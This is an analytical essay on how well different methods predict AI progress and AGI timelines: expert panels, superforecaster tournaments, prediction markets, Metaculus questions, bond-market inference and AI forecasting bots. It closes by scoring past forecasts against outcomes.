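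Experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as the Industrial Revolution. Level 10, the highest, is an event like the rise of humans. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

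Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages do not show. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Level 8 was the experts' most common choice for the likeliest outcome, and the share choosing it grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

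Level 9 matches the usual definition of transformative AI. In spring 2026, all the experts gave an average chance of 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35% for transformative AI by 2040. Their AGI answers, however, imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039. Both figures can be right, because AI might transform society without matching people in every desk job, and because the first figure is an average while the second comes from medians. But a newspaper could report either one as the experts' chance of transformative AI within about 14 years.

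The institute will never score the impact question because it considers the answer too subjective. In the first wave, it instead offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful reasons. The change over nine months therefore shows that these panelists came to expect more from AI, but not whether they became more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that XPT participants, especially superforecasters, had tended to underestimate AI progress on measurable questions.

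### What the superforecasters meant about ForecastBench

A later dispute also concerned the difference between forecasting a measurable event and believing in what that event is supposed to represent. ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast, compares them with people, including superforecasters. Epoch AI explains that some of its questions come from prediction markets and that software generates others from databases. Participants in LEAP's fifth wave forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. A February 2026 blog post about the results called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

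Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to that description. It cited the institute's full report, in which many of those who gave early dates said that beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much. The superforecasters' score came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgement.

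AI systems also get many attempts. Suppose five systems take the test every two weeks, and each has a 2% chance of beating the superforecasters by luck each time. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success within a year would be 1 − 0.98¹³⁰, or 93%. The true figure would be lower because similar systems tend to make similar mistakes, but a forecaster could reasonably expect an early win for this reason alone.

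Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The blog post also said that the milestone's significance was debated. "Bullish" is a fair description of the dates, but a poor one of people who expected AI to win partly because of how the test works. The superforecasters didn't all agree, and one thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. LEAP could have also asked when a government would get better forecasts from AI than from a team of superforecasters. The gap between the two dates would have shown how much of the expected win came from the benchmark's design.

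## Prediction markets and open forecasting platforms

LEAP's organisers choose their panelists and decide when to question them. On prediction markets and open forecasting platforms, participants decide for themselves whether and when to forecast, and anyone can look up the published number on any day. The drawbacks are that nobody controls who takes part and that, for an event many years away, a market price can differ greatly from what the traders believe.

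### From individual views to one number

The Information calls Kalshi and Polymarket the two biggest prediction markets. People trade on both with real money, and each trade needs somebody to take the other side. The displayed percentage may not be a price at which anyone can trade. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, "yes" on $1.50–1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents amounts to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, and the site displayed the midpoint of the buying and selling prices for "yes", 65.5%. With fewer traders, the gap between those prices can be much wider. If "yes" costs 40 cents and "no" costs 90, the price of "yes" could be anywhere between 10 and 40 cents.

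Manifold uses play money, and a program trades with anyone who wants to bet. A simple version of such a program starts with 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares and keeps the product of the two numbers at 10,000. If a trader pays 50 units for "yes", the program turns the money into 50 new shares of each kind, then gives the trader 83.3 "yes" shares to bring the product back to 10,000. The pool now has 66.7 "yes" shares and 150 "no" shares, and the forecast, which is the "no" shares' fraction of the pool, rises from 50% to 69%.

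Each person on Metaculus enters a probability or a full probability distribution instead of trading, and the platform scores it once the answer is known. Metaculus publishes the median forecast for yes-or-no questions and averages people's distributions for quantities, giving recent forecasts more weight in both cases. If it treats dates like other quantities, its AGI dates come from averaging probabilities, as ESPAI's do. Forecasts of the same age count equally, whereas in a market people with more money have more influence.

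### A contract that takes nine years to pay

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within nine years, the true chance of that is 50%, safe savings earn 4% a year, and the market pays no interest on stakes. Over nine years, savings grow by a factor of 1.04⁹, or about 1.42. The contract's expected payout is 50 cents, so nobody should pay more than 0.50/1.42, or about 35 cents, for "yes".

The same 35-cent limit applies to "no", and a "no" price of 35 cents corresponds to a "yes" price of 65. Any "yes" price between 35 and 65 cents can therefore persist, because nobody gains by correcting it. For example, if "yes" costs 60 cents, a trader who knows that this is too high can buy "no" for 40 cents and expect 50 cents back, but the same 40 cents in savings would have grown to 57.

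The range is about 30 cents wide whatever the true chance is:

| True chance | Lowest price that can persist | Highest price that can persist |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 cents | 33 cents |
| 20% | 14 cents | 44 cents |
| 50% | 35 cents | 65 cents |
| 80% | 56 cents | 86 cents |

Conversely, a price of 30 cents is compatible with a true chance anywhere from under 1% to about 43%. The problem mostly disappears for short contracts. The range is about 4 cents wide with one year to run and 11 cents wide with three.

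The interest traders give up by tying up their money also affects who trades. Two people can agree on a price only if the most one would pay for "yes" and the most the other would pay for "no" add up to at least $1. Over nine years, their probabilities must differ by at least 42 percentage points for this to happen. A long contract should therefore attract mainly people with extreme views, along with some who haven't thought about interest.

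Traders can sell early instead of waiting nine years. Someone who buys at 40 cents and sells at 50 within a year makes 25%. Such trades can bring a wrong price closer to the truth, but only if traders who spot the error expect others to agree with them soon.

A market can fix much of the problem by paying interest on the current value of each position. At 4% the range closes, and at 3% it shrinks to about 8 cents. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it would pay interest on open positions. But some traders expect to earn more elsewhere than they would from savings. A trader who expects AGI soon may also expect shares in AI companies to return 10% a year. She should then pay at most 21 cents for a contract she thinks is 50% likely to pay if the market pays no interest, and at most 30 cents if it pays 4%. So the people most convinced that AGI is near may be the least willing to tie up money in a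 bet on it.

#### Winning money that has changed its value

People who make an ordinary bet assume that a dollar will be worth about the same whoever wins. Transformative AI could break that assumption. An extra dollar will matter little to the winner if AI makes everyone rich, and no one will be alive to receive the winnings if it kills everyone.

Suppose every trader gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving and thinks a dollar will be worth only 40% as much to them if AGI arrives. A "yes" contract is then worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A dollar kept in the bank is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.7, because its owner has it whether or not AGI arrives. Traders will pay 0.2/0.7, or about 29 cents, for a contract that they all believe is 50% likely to pay.

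The error can also go the other way. If AGI ends most paid work and people have to live on what they own, a dollar might be worth 2.5 times as much afterwards, and the same calculation gives a price of 71 cents. Paying interest on stakes does not correct either error.

### The two main Metaculus questions

Metaculus avoids these distortions because its forecasters stake no money, so its dates depend more on what the questions require. Two of them get most of the attention. One is about a "weakly general" AI system and the other about a "general" one, and each requires a single system to pass four tests:

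| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test (seeming human to a judge) of the kind set for the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge or reasoning | Score at least 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and 90% on average |
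| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions |

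Manifold reproduces the rules for deciding when general AI has arrived. A public demonstration of all four abilities would count, and so would a credible statement by the developers that their system has them. Otherwise the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote.

Some of these details could delay the date for reasons largely unrelated to AI's abilities. A system that learned from much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. MMLU's answer key is also unreliable in places. Gema and colleagues reported in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they checked contained errors, which could make 75% in that subject hard to reach even with perfect knowledge of virology.

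#### How the dates have moved

The median forecast for general AI fell from about 2070 to the early 2030s. Forecasters saw a great deal of progress over that period, but the question's criteria also changed. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, and its present criteria include the APPS benchmark, which didn't exist until May 2021, so they can't be the original ones. Without forecasts made just before and after the rewording, nobody can say how much of the fall came from it.

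The more recent figures are easier to interpret:

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1,499 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | | about 1,800 |
| About July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | about 1,900 |

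The first and last rows come from Metaculus. The February 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, which stores copies of such pages.

Between February 2025 and February 2026, the median moved three years later. Most of that shift could reflect a year passing without AGI rather than a loss of confidence in AI. The February 2025 forecast gave AGI roughly a 15% chance of arriving within the following twelve months. Since it didn't arrive, that 15% has to be redistributed, and spreading it proportionally over later dates moves the median to about September 2032. The actual median in February 2026 was only seven months later.

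The same calculation gives a median of about August 2033 for July 2026. The published median was nearly three years earlier, so something else must have changed. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about AI, new people may have joined, or some may have started to read the criteria more loosely. The median for weakly general AI also moved, from June 2028 in Metaculus's June 2026 figures to September 2027 in figures from about a month later. Such a quick change suggests a reaction to news, but the medians don't show which news.

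Another Metaculus question suggests that the model-car requirement makes the general-AI date later. It asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median in Metaculus's figures from about July 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Only 357 people answered, and adding medians is rough, but the simplest explanation is that many forecasters expect a superintelligence to exist before a robot that can assemble the model Ferrari.

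The criteria may also be too easy to meet. In Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that meets the criteria will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. The price was 76%, though very few people had traded.

### What Kalshi and Polymarket traders bet on

The real-money contracts mostly avoid technical criteria by asking whether a company will *announce* that it has AGI. These were the prices in the spring and early summer of 2026:

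| Contract | Date of price | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Early June 2026 | 12% |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi: any company announces AGI | June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |

The Polymarket price comes from *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* on ClearMarket, a site that collects market prices. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, lists Kalshi's contracts in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*

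The "any company" rules require a company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. A firm that wants publicity could therefore trigger the contract with an ordinary chatbot, and a cautious firm could have AGI for years without triggering it.

The prices look more like forecasts of company behaviour than of technology. Traders gave a 64% chance of an announcement in the two and a half years before 2029. If none came by then, the prices implied only a 25% chance of one in the next two years (9 of the remaining 36 percentage points), compared with about 56% at the earlier pace. This makes sense if companies either want to claim AGI soon or have reasons to avoid the word altogether. The cost of tying up money in longer contracts may also have distorted the later prices.

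In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to making the required statement. He spoke of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman gave no definition or test. Two traders who agree about what the model can do could still disagree about whether his statement counts. One could argue that a company's president speaks for the company, and the other that a personal opinion isn't an official announcement.

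Few people have put much money behind these prices. ClearMarket shows a total of $78,000 traded on the Polymarket contract by early June. Struct, a site that tracks trades, lists about 1,000 traders and $358,000 for the previous year's version. By comparison, people traded about $142 billion on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). A single wealthy enthusiast could probably move an AGI price by several points, and others would gain little by correcting it.

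### Reading a forecast from interest rates

The bond market is much larger than any prediction market, and investors in it regularly lend for 30 years. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) show whether investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect AI to have killed them by then. Either belief should make them save less and borrow more, which pushes rates up. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the three concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

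Economists often relate interest rates to growth with the equation *r* = *ρ* + *θg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of their consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. For example, if *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, and people expect 2% growth, the real rate is 3%.

For growth after AGI, the median forecast on Metaculus was 7.4% a year for the world economy five years later, although only 35 people answered. Suppose investors are certain of 2% growth for ten years and 7.4% for the twenty after that. The 30-year real rate should then be about 6.6%. If they give that future a 50% chance and otherwise expect 2% throughout, the rate should be about 4.3%. (It isn't halfway between 3% and 6.6% because the bond's price is an average of its values in the two futures, and the bond is worth much more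 in the slow one.)

A 50% chance that growth rises to 7.4% after ten years adds only 1.3 percentage points to interest rates. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can move rates by that much, so low rates are good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of such growth, but much weaker evidence that they don't see a substantial chance of it.

Critics also question whether expecting AI should raise interest rates at all. If AI replaces workers and enriches the owners of capital, people who live on salaries have good reason to save more before it arrives. Metaculus forecasters expect that kind of disruption. Their median forecast, from only 28 people, was that about 40% of Americans would be in work five years after AGI, compared with around 60% in recent years. In the formula, *g* should be the growth that savers expect in their own consumption, which could be low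 or negative for many of them while the economy booms. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases made investors expect AI sooner, yields should have risen according to the simple argument.

Another objection is that the people who expect AGI soon don't have enough money to move the bond market, while those who do aren't thinking about AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that believers could get rich by betting on higher rates. They would profit as soon as other investors came to agree with them, possibly years before AGI. But if that takes ten years, a believer has to pay to hold the position all that time, much like the trader with the nine-year contract.

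### Who takes part

People choose which Metaculus questions to answer. By July 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when AGI would arrive, but only 98 had forecast who would develop it. People who find AGI plausible are probably more likely to answer either question. Suppose half of a platform's users would give AGI a 60% chance by 2035 and the other half 20%. If the first half are three times as likely to answer, the published average is 50% instead of 40%.

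Real-money markets attract different participants. Gouker reports that about $68 billion of Kalshi's trading in that quarter involved parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all happen. On Robinhood, a broker that offers similar contracts, about 70% of the trading was on sport. A market with so many sports bettors can still forecast AI well, since a few well-informed traders can set the price if correcting it is profitable. But correcting the price is often unprofitable when a contract is thinly traded and lasts for years.

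Participants also see one another's forecasts. Metaculus shows the community's median and quartiles next to where a participant enters a forecast, which is an obvious anchor. Platforms and surveys are not independent of each other, just as the XPT was not independent of them, since forecasters can read the surveys and researchers can look up Metaculus. This weakens the argument by Sarma and colleagues that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, including surveys and forecasting platforms.

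### AI systems among the forecasters

Many of the forecasters on these platforms are now AI systems. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer some of the same questions as ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. A score of zero means that the ten best bots as a team matched the Pros, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history:

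| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Two equally good teams would show a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 about 94% of the time, so the Pros' lead is very weak evidence that they forecast better than the bots. Fewer individual Pros beat every bot in summer (four) than in spring (nine of ten).

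Bots have also done well against the wider public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such bots, but a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. As Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected, ForecastBench still relies on the superforecasters' answers from 2024, whereas in the Metaculus tournaments people and bots answer the same questions in the same months.

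These results come from short-range questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Like superforecasters, bots have no record on questions that take decades to resolve. AI progress may be especially hard for them to forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year.

A platform that admits bots has to decide how much weight to give them. Many run on the same few models, so their errors are likely to be similar. Suppose 100 people put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40% on average, and 200 bots built on one model all say 70%. Weighting every account equally gives 60%, while counting the 200 bots as one forecaster gives just over 40%. Adding weaker bots can also make the combined forecast worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below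 the team of ten.

Bots can also copy people. The tournament organisers hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but on an open question a bot can read the community's median and repeat it with small changes. The crowd then looks larger but contains no more information. Metaculus lets bots compete in the Metaculus Cup but gives them no prizes there, which removes one reason to enter many near-copies.

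In real-money markets, good bots should quickly correct the prices of short contracts, because they can profit from a mistake within weeks. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. But better forecasting doesn't narrow the 30-cent range on a nine-year contract, because even a bot that knows the true chance to the nearest percent does better by leaving its owner's money in savings.

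An organiser can also question a forecasting bot directly, without a market. Markets handle conditional questions awkwardly, because they have to refund every stake when the condition isn't met. With a bot, the organiser can ask twice when AGI will arrive, once assuming that robots can wire a house by 2028 and once assuming that they can't. The answers need checking, because Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025.

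## Which methods have matched AI progress so far

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet. But many of the same exercises produced forecasts about mathematics competitions, programming tests and company revenue, and some of those can now be checked against outcomes.

### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison uses questions chosen before anyone knew the answers. Suppose a panel forecasts twenty measures of AI progress and is too slow on ten and too fast on ten. A writer who later picks five of them will tend to remember the ones that made news, which are mostly those where AI did more than people expected. If the panel was too slow on four of those five, it will look biased toward slow progress, even though it erred equally often in both directions across all twenty.

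The forecasts should also date from the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes an online survey about the year ahead that the website AI Digest ran in the winter of 2024–25. One question asked for the best score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The record was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had reached about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from after it was about 10% above. The question hadn't changed, so the news probably accounts for most of the difference.

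As with the Millennium Prize question, judging forecasts before their deadlines favours people who expected fast progress, because AI can beat a forecast score early but can't fall short of it until the deadline.

Forecasts can also fail together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance and eight of them happen. If the events were independent, eight or more would happen about once in 2.7 million tries, and the forecaster would look very unreliable. But if all ten depend on somebody finding a better way to train models to reason, and that has a 10% chance, all ten happen together one time in ten. The eight apparent mistakes may therefore be one mistake, or none. The rapid progress in AI mathematics since late 2024 looks like a common cause of this kind, and it affects a large share of the forecasts now cited.

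### Forecasts and outcomes

The XPT figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The LEAP figures come from Murphy and colleagues and from the institute's later posts, and several of the latest outcomes come from Todd. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

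| Asked | Method | Group | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Questionnaire (ESPAI) | AI researchers | AI writes a good high-school essay by 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too slow |
| 2016 | Questionnaire (ESPAI) | AI researchers | A robot folds laundry as well as shop staff by about 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year too fast |
| 2023 | Questionnaire (ESPAI) | AI researchers | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem by 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too slow |
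| December 2024 | Questionnaire (ESPAI) | AI researchers | Much the same, by about 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too slow |
| 2022 | Tournament (XPT) | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.95 |
| 2022 | Tournament (XPT) | Domain experts | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.84 |
| Winter 2024–25 | Online survey | Volunteers, many working in AI | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
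| Winter 2024–25 | Online survey | The same | Three AI companies' revenue reaches $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| April 2025 | Scenario (AI 2027) | Its authors | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| April 2025 | Scenario (AI 2027) | Its authors | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | 42% too low |
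| 2025 | Panel (LEAP) | Experts | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | At least 19 points too low |
| 2025 | Panel (LEAP) | Public | 50% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | At least 44 points too low |
| Late 2025 | Panel (LEAP) | Experts | 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems in 2026 | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
| Spring 2026 | Panel (LEAP) | Superforecasters, experts, public | Time horizon of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Not final until the year ends |

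Most of these forecasts were too slow, whatever the method. But several rows concern mathematics, so the table contains fewer independent tests than rows.

### Researchers did well on early milestones and badly on mathematics

The 2016 survey covered 32 specific milestones, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that those forecast to arrive within a decade would show how reliable the experts were. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts and judged them "just right" overall. AI had started writing high-school essays about four years earlier than forecast. It still couldn't fold laundry, which the researchers had expected by about 2022, or beat people at the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected by about 2019. Zhang and colleagues had earlier counted two milestones reached, compared with about four forecast, which is also consistent with the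 experts having no large bias toward dates that are too early or too late.

The 2023 survey is harder to score. Several of its easier milestones, such as building a payment website from scratch, had 50% dates around 2028, so counting only those AI has already reached would select the ones that came early. But its forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem has clearly failed, as has the December 2024 survey's. Todd reports that the later survey's median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

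An error of 28 years is not necessarily as bad as it sounds, because a median of 2054 allows for earlier dates. If the typical researcher thought the chance was the same every year, a median about 30 years away implies a 4% chance of the event happening within the 21 months it took. That is a bad forecast, but events that a well-calibrated person gives a 4% chance still happen about one time in 25.

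LEAP's experts forecast a much earlier date than the survey's, but the two groups gave almost the same low probability to what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 experts a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, and their median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040. On the same assumption of a constant yearly chance, this puts the 50% date around 2037, some 17 years before the survey's, but implies only about a 6% chance by September 2026.

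The LEAP question also required less of AI, which only had to "substantially assist". The LEAP experts answered a few weeks after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, while the survey's respondents answered before that. So even the difference between the two medians isn't good evidence that a standing panel forecasts better than a one-off questionnaire.

People who follow AI closely missed it as well. Todd, a LEAP panelist, gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, listed five tasks that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One of the five tasks was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

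Open platforms don't have a result here yet. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. The question requires that an AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so it can stay open well after the proof is finished.

### The tournament's accuracy study

The XPT is the best comparison of superforecasters with experts, because both groups answered the same questions in the same months. On 38 resolved questions about AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

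On AI alone the experts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
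| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surely aren't independent, since better language models raise all of these scores. If they were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If one underlying surprise produced all four, the right ratio is closer to that of a typical single question, about three.

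The climate questions suggest another explanation. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, experts were more optimistic about their own field than superforecasters were, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, but the same pattern would appear if experts generally tend to believe in their field.

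Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. An organiser with a limited budget would have gained more by asking extra people from either group than by working out which group to ask.

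Two crude formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, also did better than the individual forecasters. The group median may have beaten the no-change formula (the evidence is weak), but it did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have given very inaccurate forecasts for AI benchmarks.

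### Coding, the time horizon and revenue

LEAP's experts made their 14% forecast for hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and they expected 33% only by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

That set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that typically solves a fifth of such problems would get five or more right about 16% of the time. The question counts the best score, so chance can raise the outcome but not lower it. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight correct answers, and such a model would hardly ever get that many by luck. The forecast was too low, but the size of the error is uncertain.

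The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey underestimated how fast the time horizon would grow. The expected rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours implies a doubling every seven months. In early April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had revised their estimates of the current doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At that pace, 1.5 hours in April becomes 5.5 to 6.4 hours in December. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours was on track.

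The panel seems to have extended an older, slower trend. Todd explains his own errors from 2025 in a similar way. He couldn't tell whether the 2024 speedup in progress would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the older and newer trends.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted revenue much less accurately than benchmark scores. They were close on most benchmarks, and on average about 77% of their 80% intervals contained the true value, compared with 58% for revenue. Although half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, they underestimated AI companies' revenue a year ahead by nearly half.

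Part of the error came from the question, which gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion a year, using a figure for OpenAI that was some months old. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the number shown. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, which would have removed roughly 40% of the error. Cotra forecast $17 billion and thinks she got there by multiplying the number in the question.

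Thirteen forecasters on Metaculus (2024) estimated the combined publicly reported revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI at $29.9 billion, which was almost exactly right. But they could revise their forecasts until the end of 2025, as the companies' results came out. In a comparison with a survey from the previous winter, Metaculus would look better mostly because its forecasters had later information. A fair comparison would use the Metaculus estimate from December 2024.

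Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, provided a better test of Metaculus by analysing a tournament on AI progress with prize money. Forecasters in the tournament also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The analysis summarises earlier ones, which found that the site's AI forecasts were better than chance but less accurate than its forecasts on other subjects.

### Were company leaders the best forecasters?

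Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, ranks the groups by how well they predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public expected the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders expected advances slightly too early. Todd thinks someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

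Much of this agrees with the rest of the record, but the ranking is weaker than it looks. Todd relies mostly on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon, revenue and research mathematics. LEAP fixed several of these questions in advance, but Todd chose which to discuss after seeing the outcomes, and most of them depend on the same improvement in reasoning and coding. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so fast progress suits his case. (He does mark his own forecasts as too slow.)

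The groups rank differently on different questions. In a 2021 contest run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, professional forecasters expected AI to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and it scored about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts had underestimated progress even more than these forecasters. In LEAP, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts or the public both for eight-hour software tasks and for AI beating superforecasters on ForecastBench. By July 2026 the best systems had roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, so the superforecasters' date for that question looks the closest.

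The leaders' place at the top is the hardest part to check, because they made remarks in interviews and essays rather than answering a fixed list of questions, and people remember the striking ones. Todd's rule about six to 18 months fits past statements, but nobody has tested it on new ones. Whether the leaders were only "slightly early" also depends on how one measures the error. If something promised in six months takes 18, the forecast is off by only a year, but the wait is three times as long as promised. An expert who predicts four years for something that takes 16 months is also off by a factor of three, in the other direction.

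By contrast, their reported private plans were too low. Epoch AI cites reports that for 2026 OpenAI was budgeting for revenue growth of about 2.2 times and Anthropic for 4 times or less. From starting points of about $21 billion and $9 billion, that growth would bring their combined revenue to at most $82 billion. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined figure at $105 billion by August. Almost all of the excess came from Anthropic, whose revenue had grown about sevenfold by the end of July. Some of that is due to accounting, because Anthropic books the full price of sales made through cloud providers while OpenAI books only its share.

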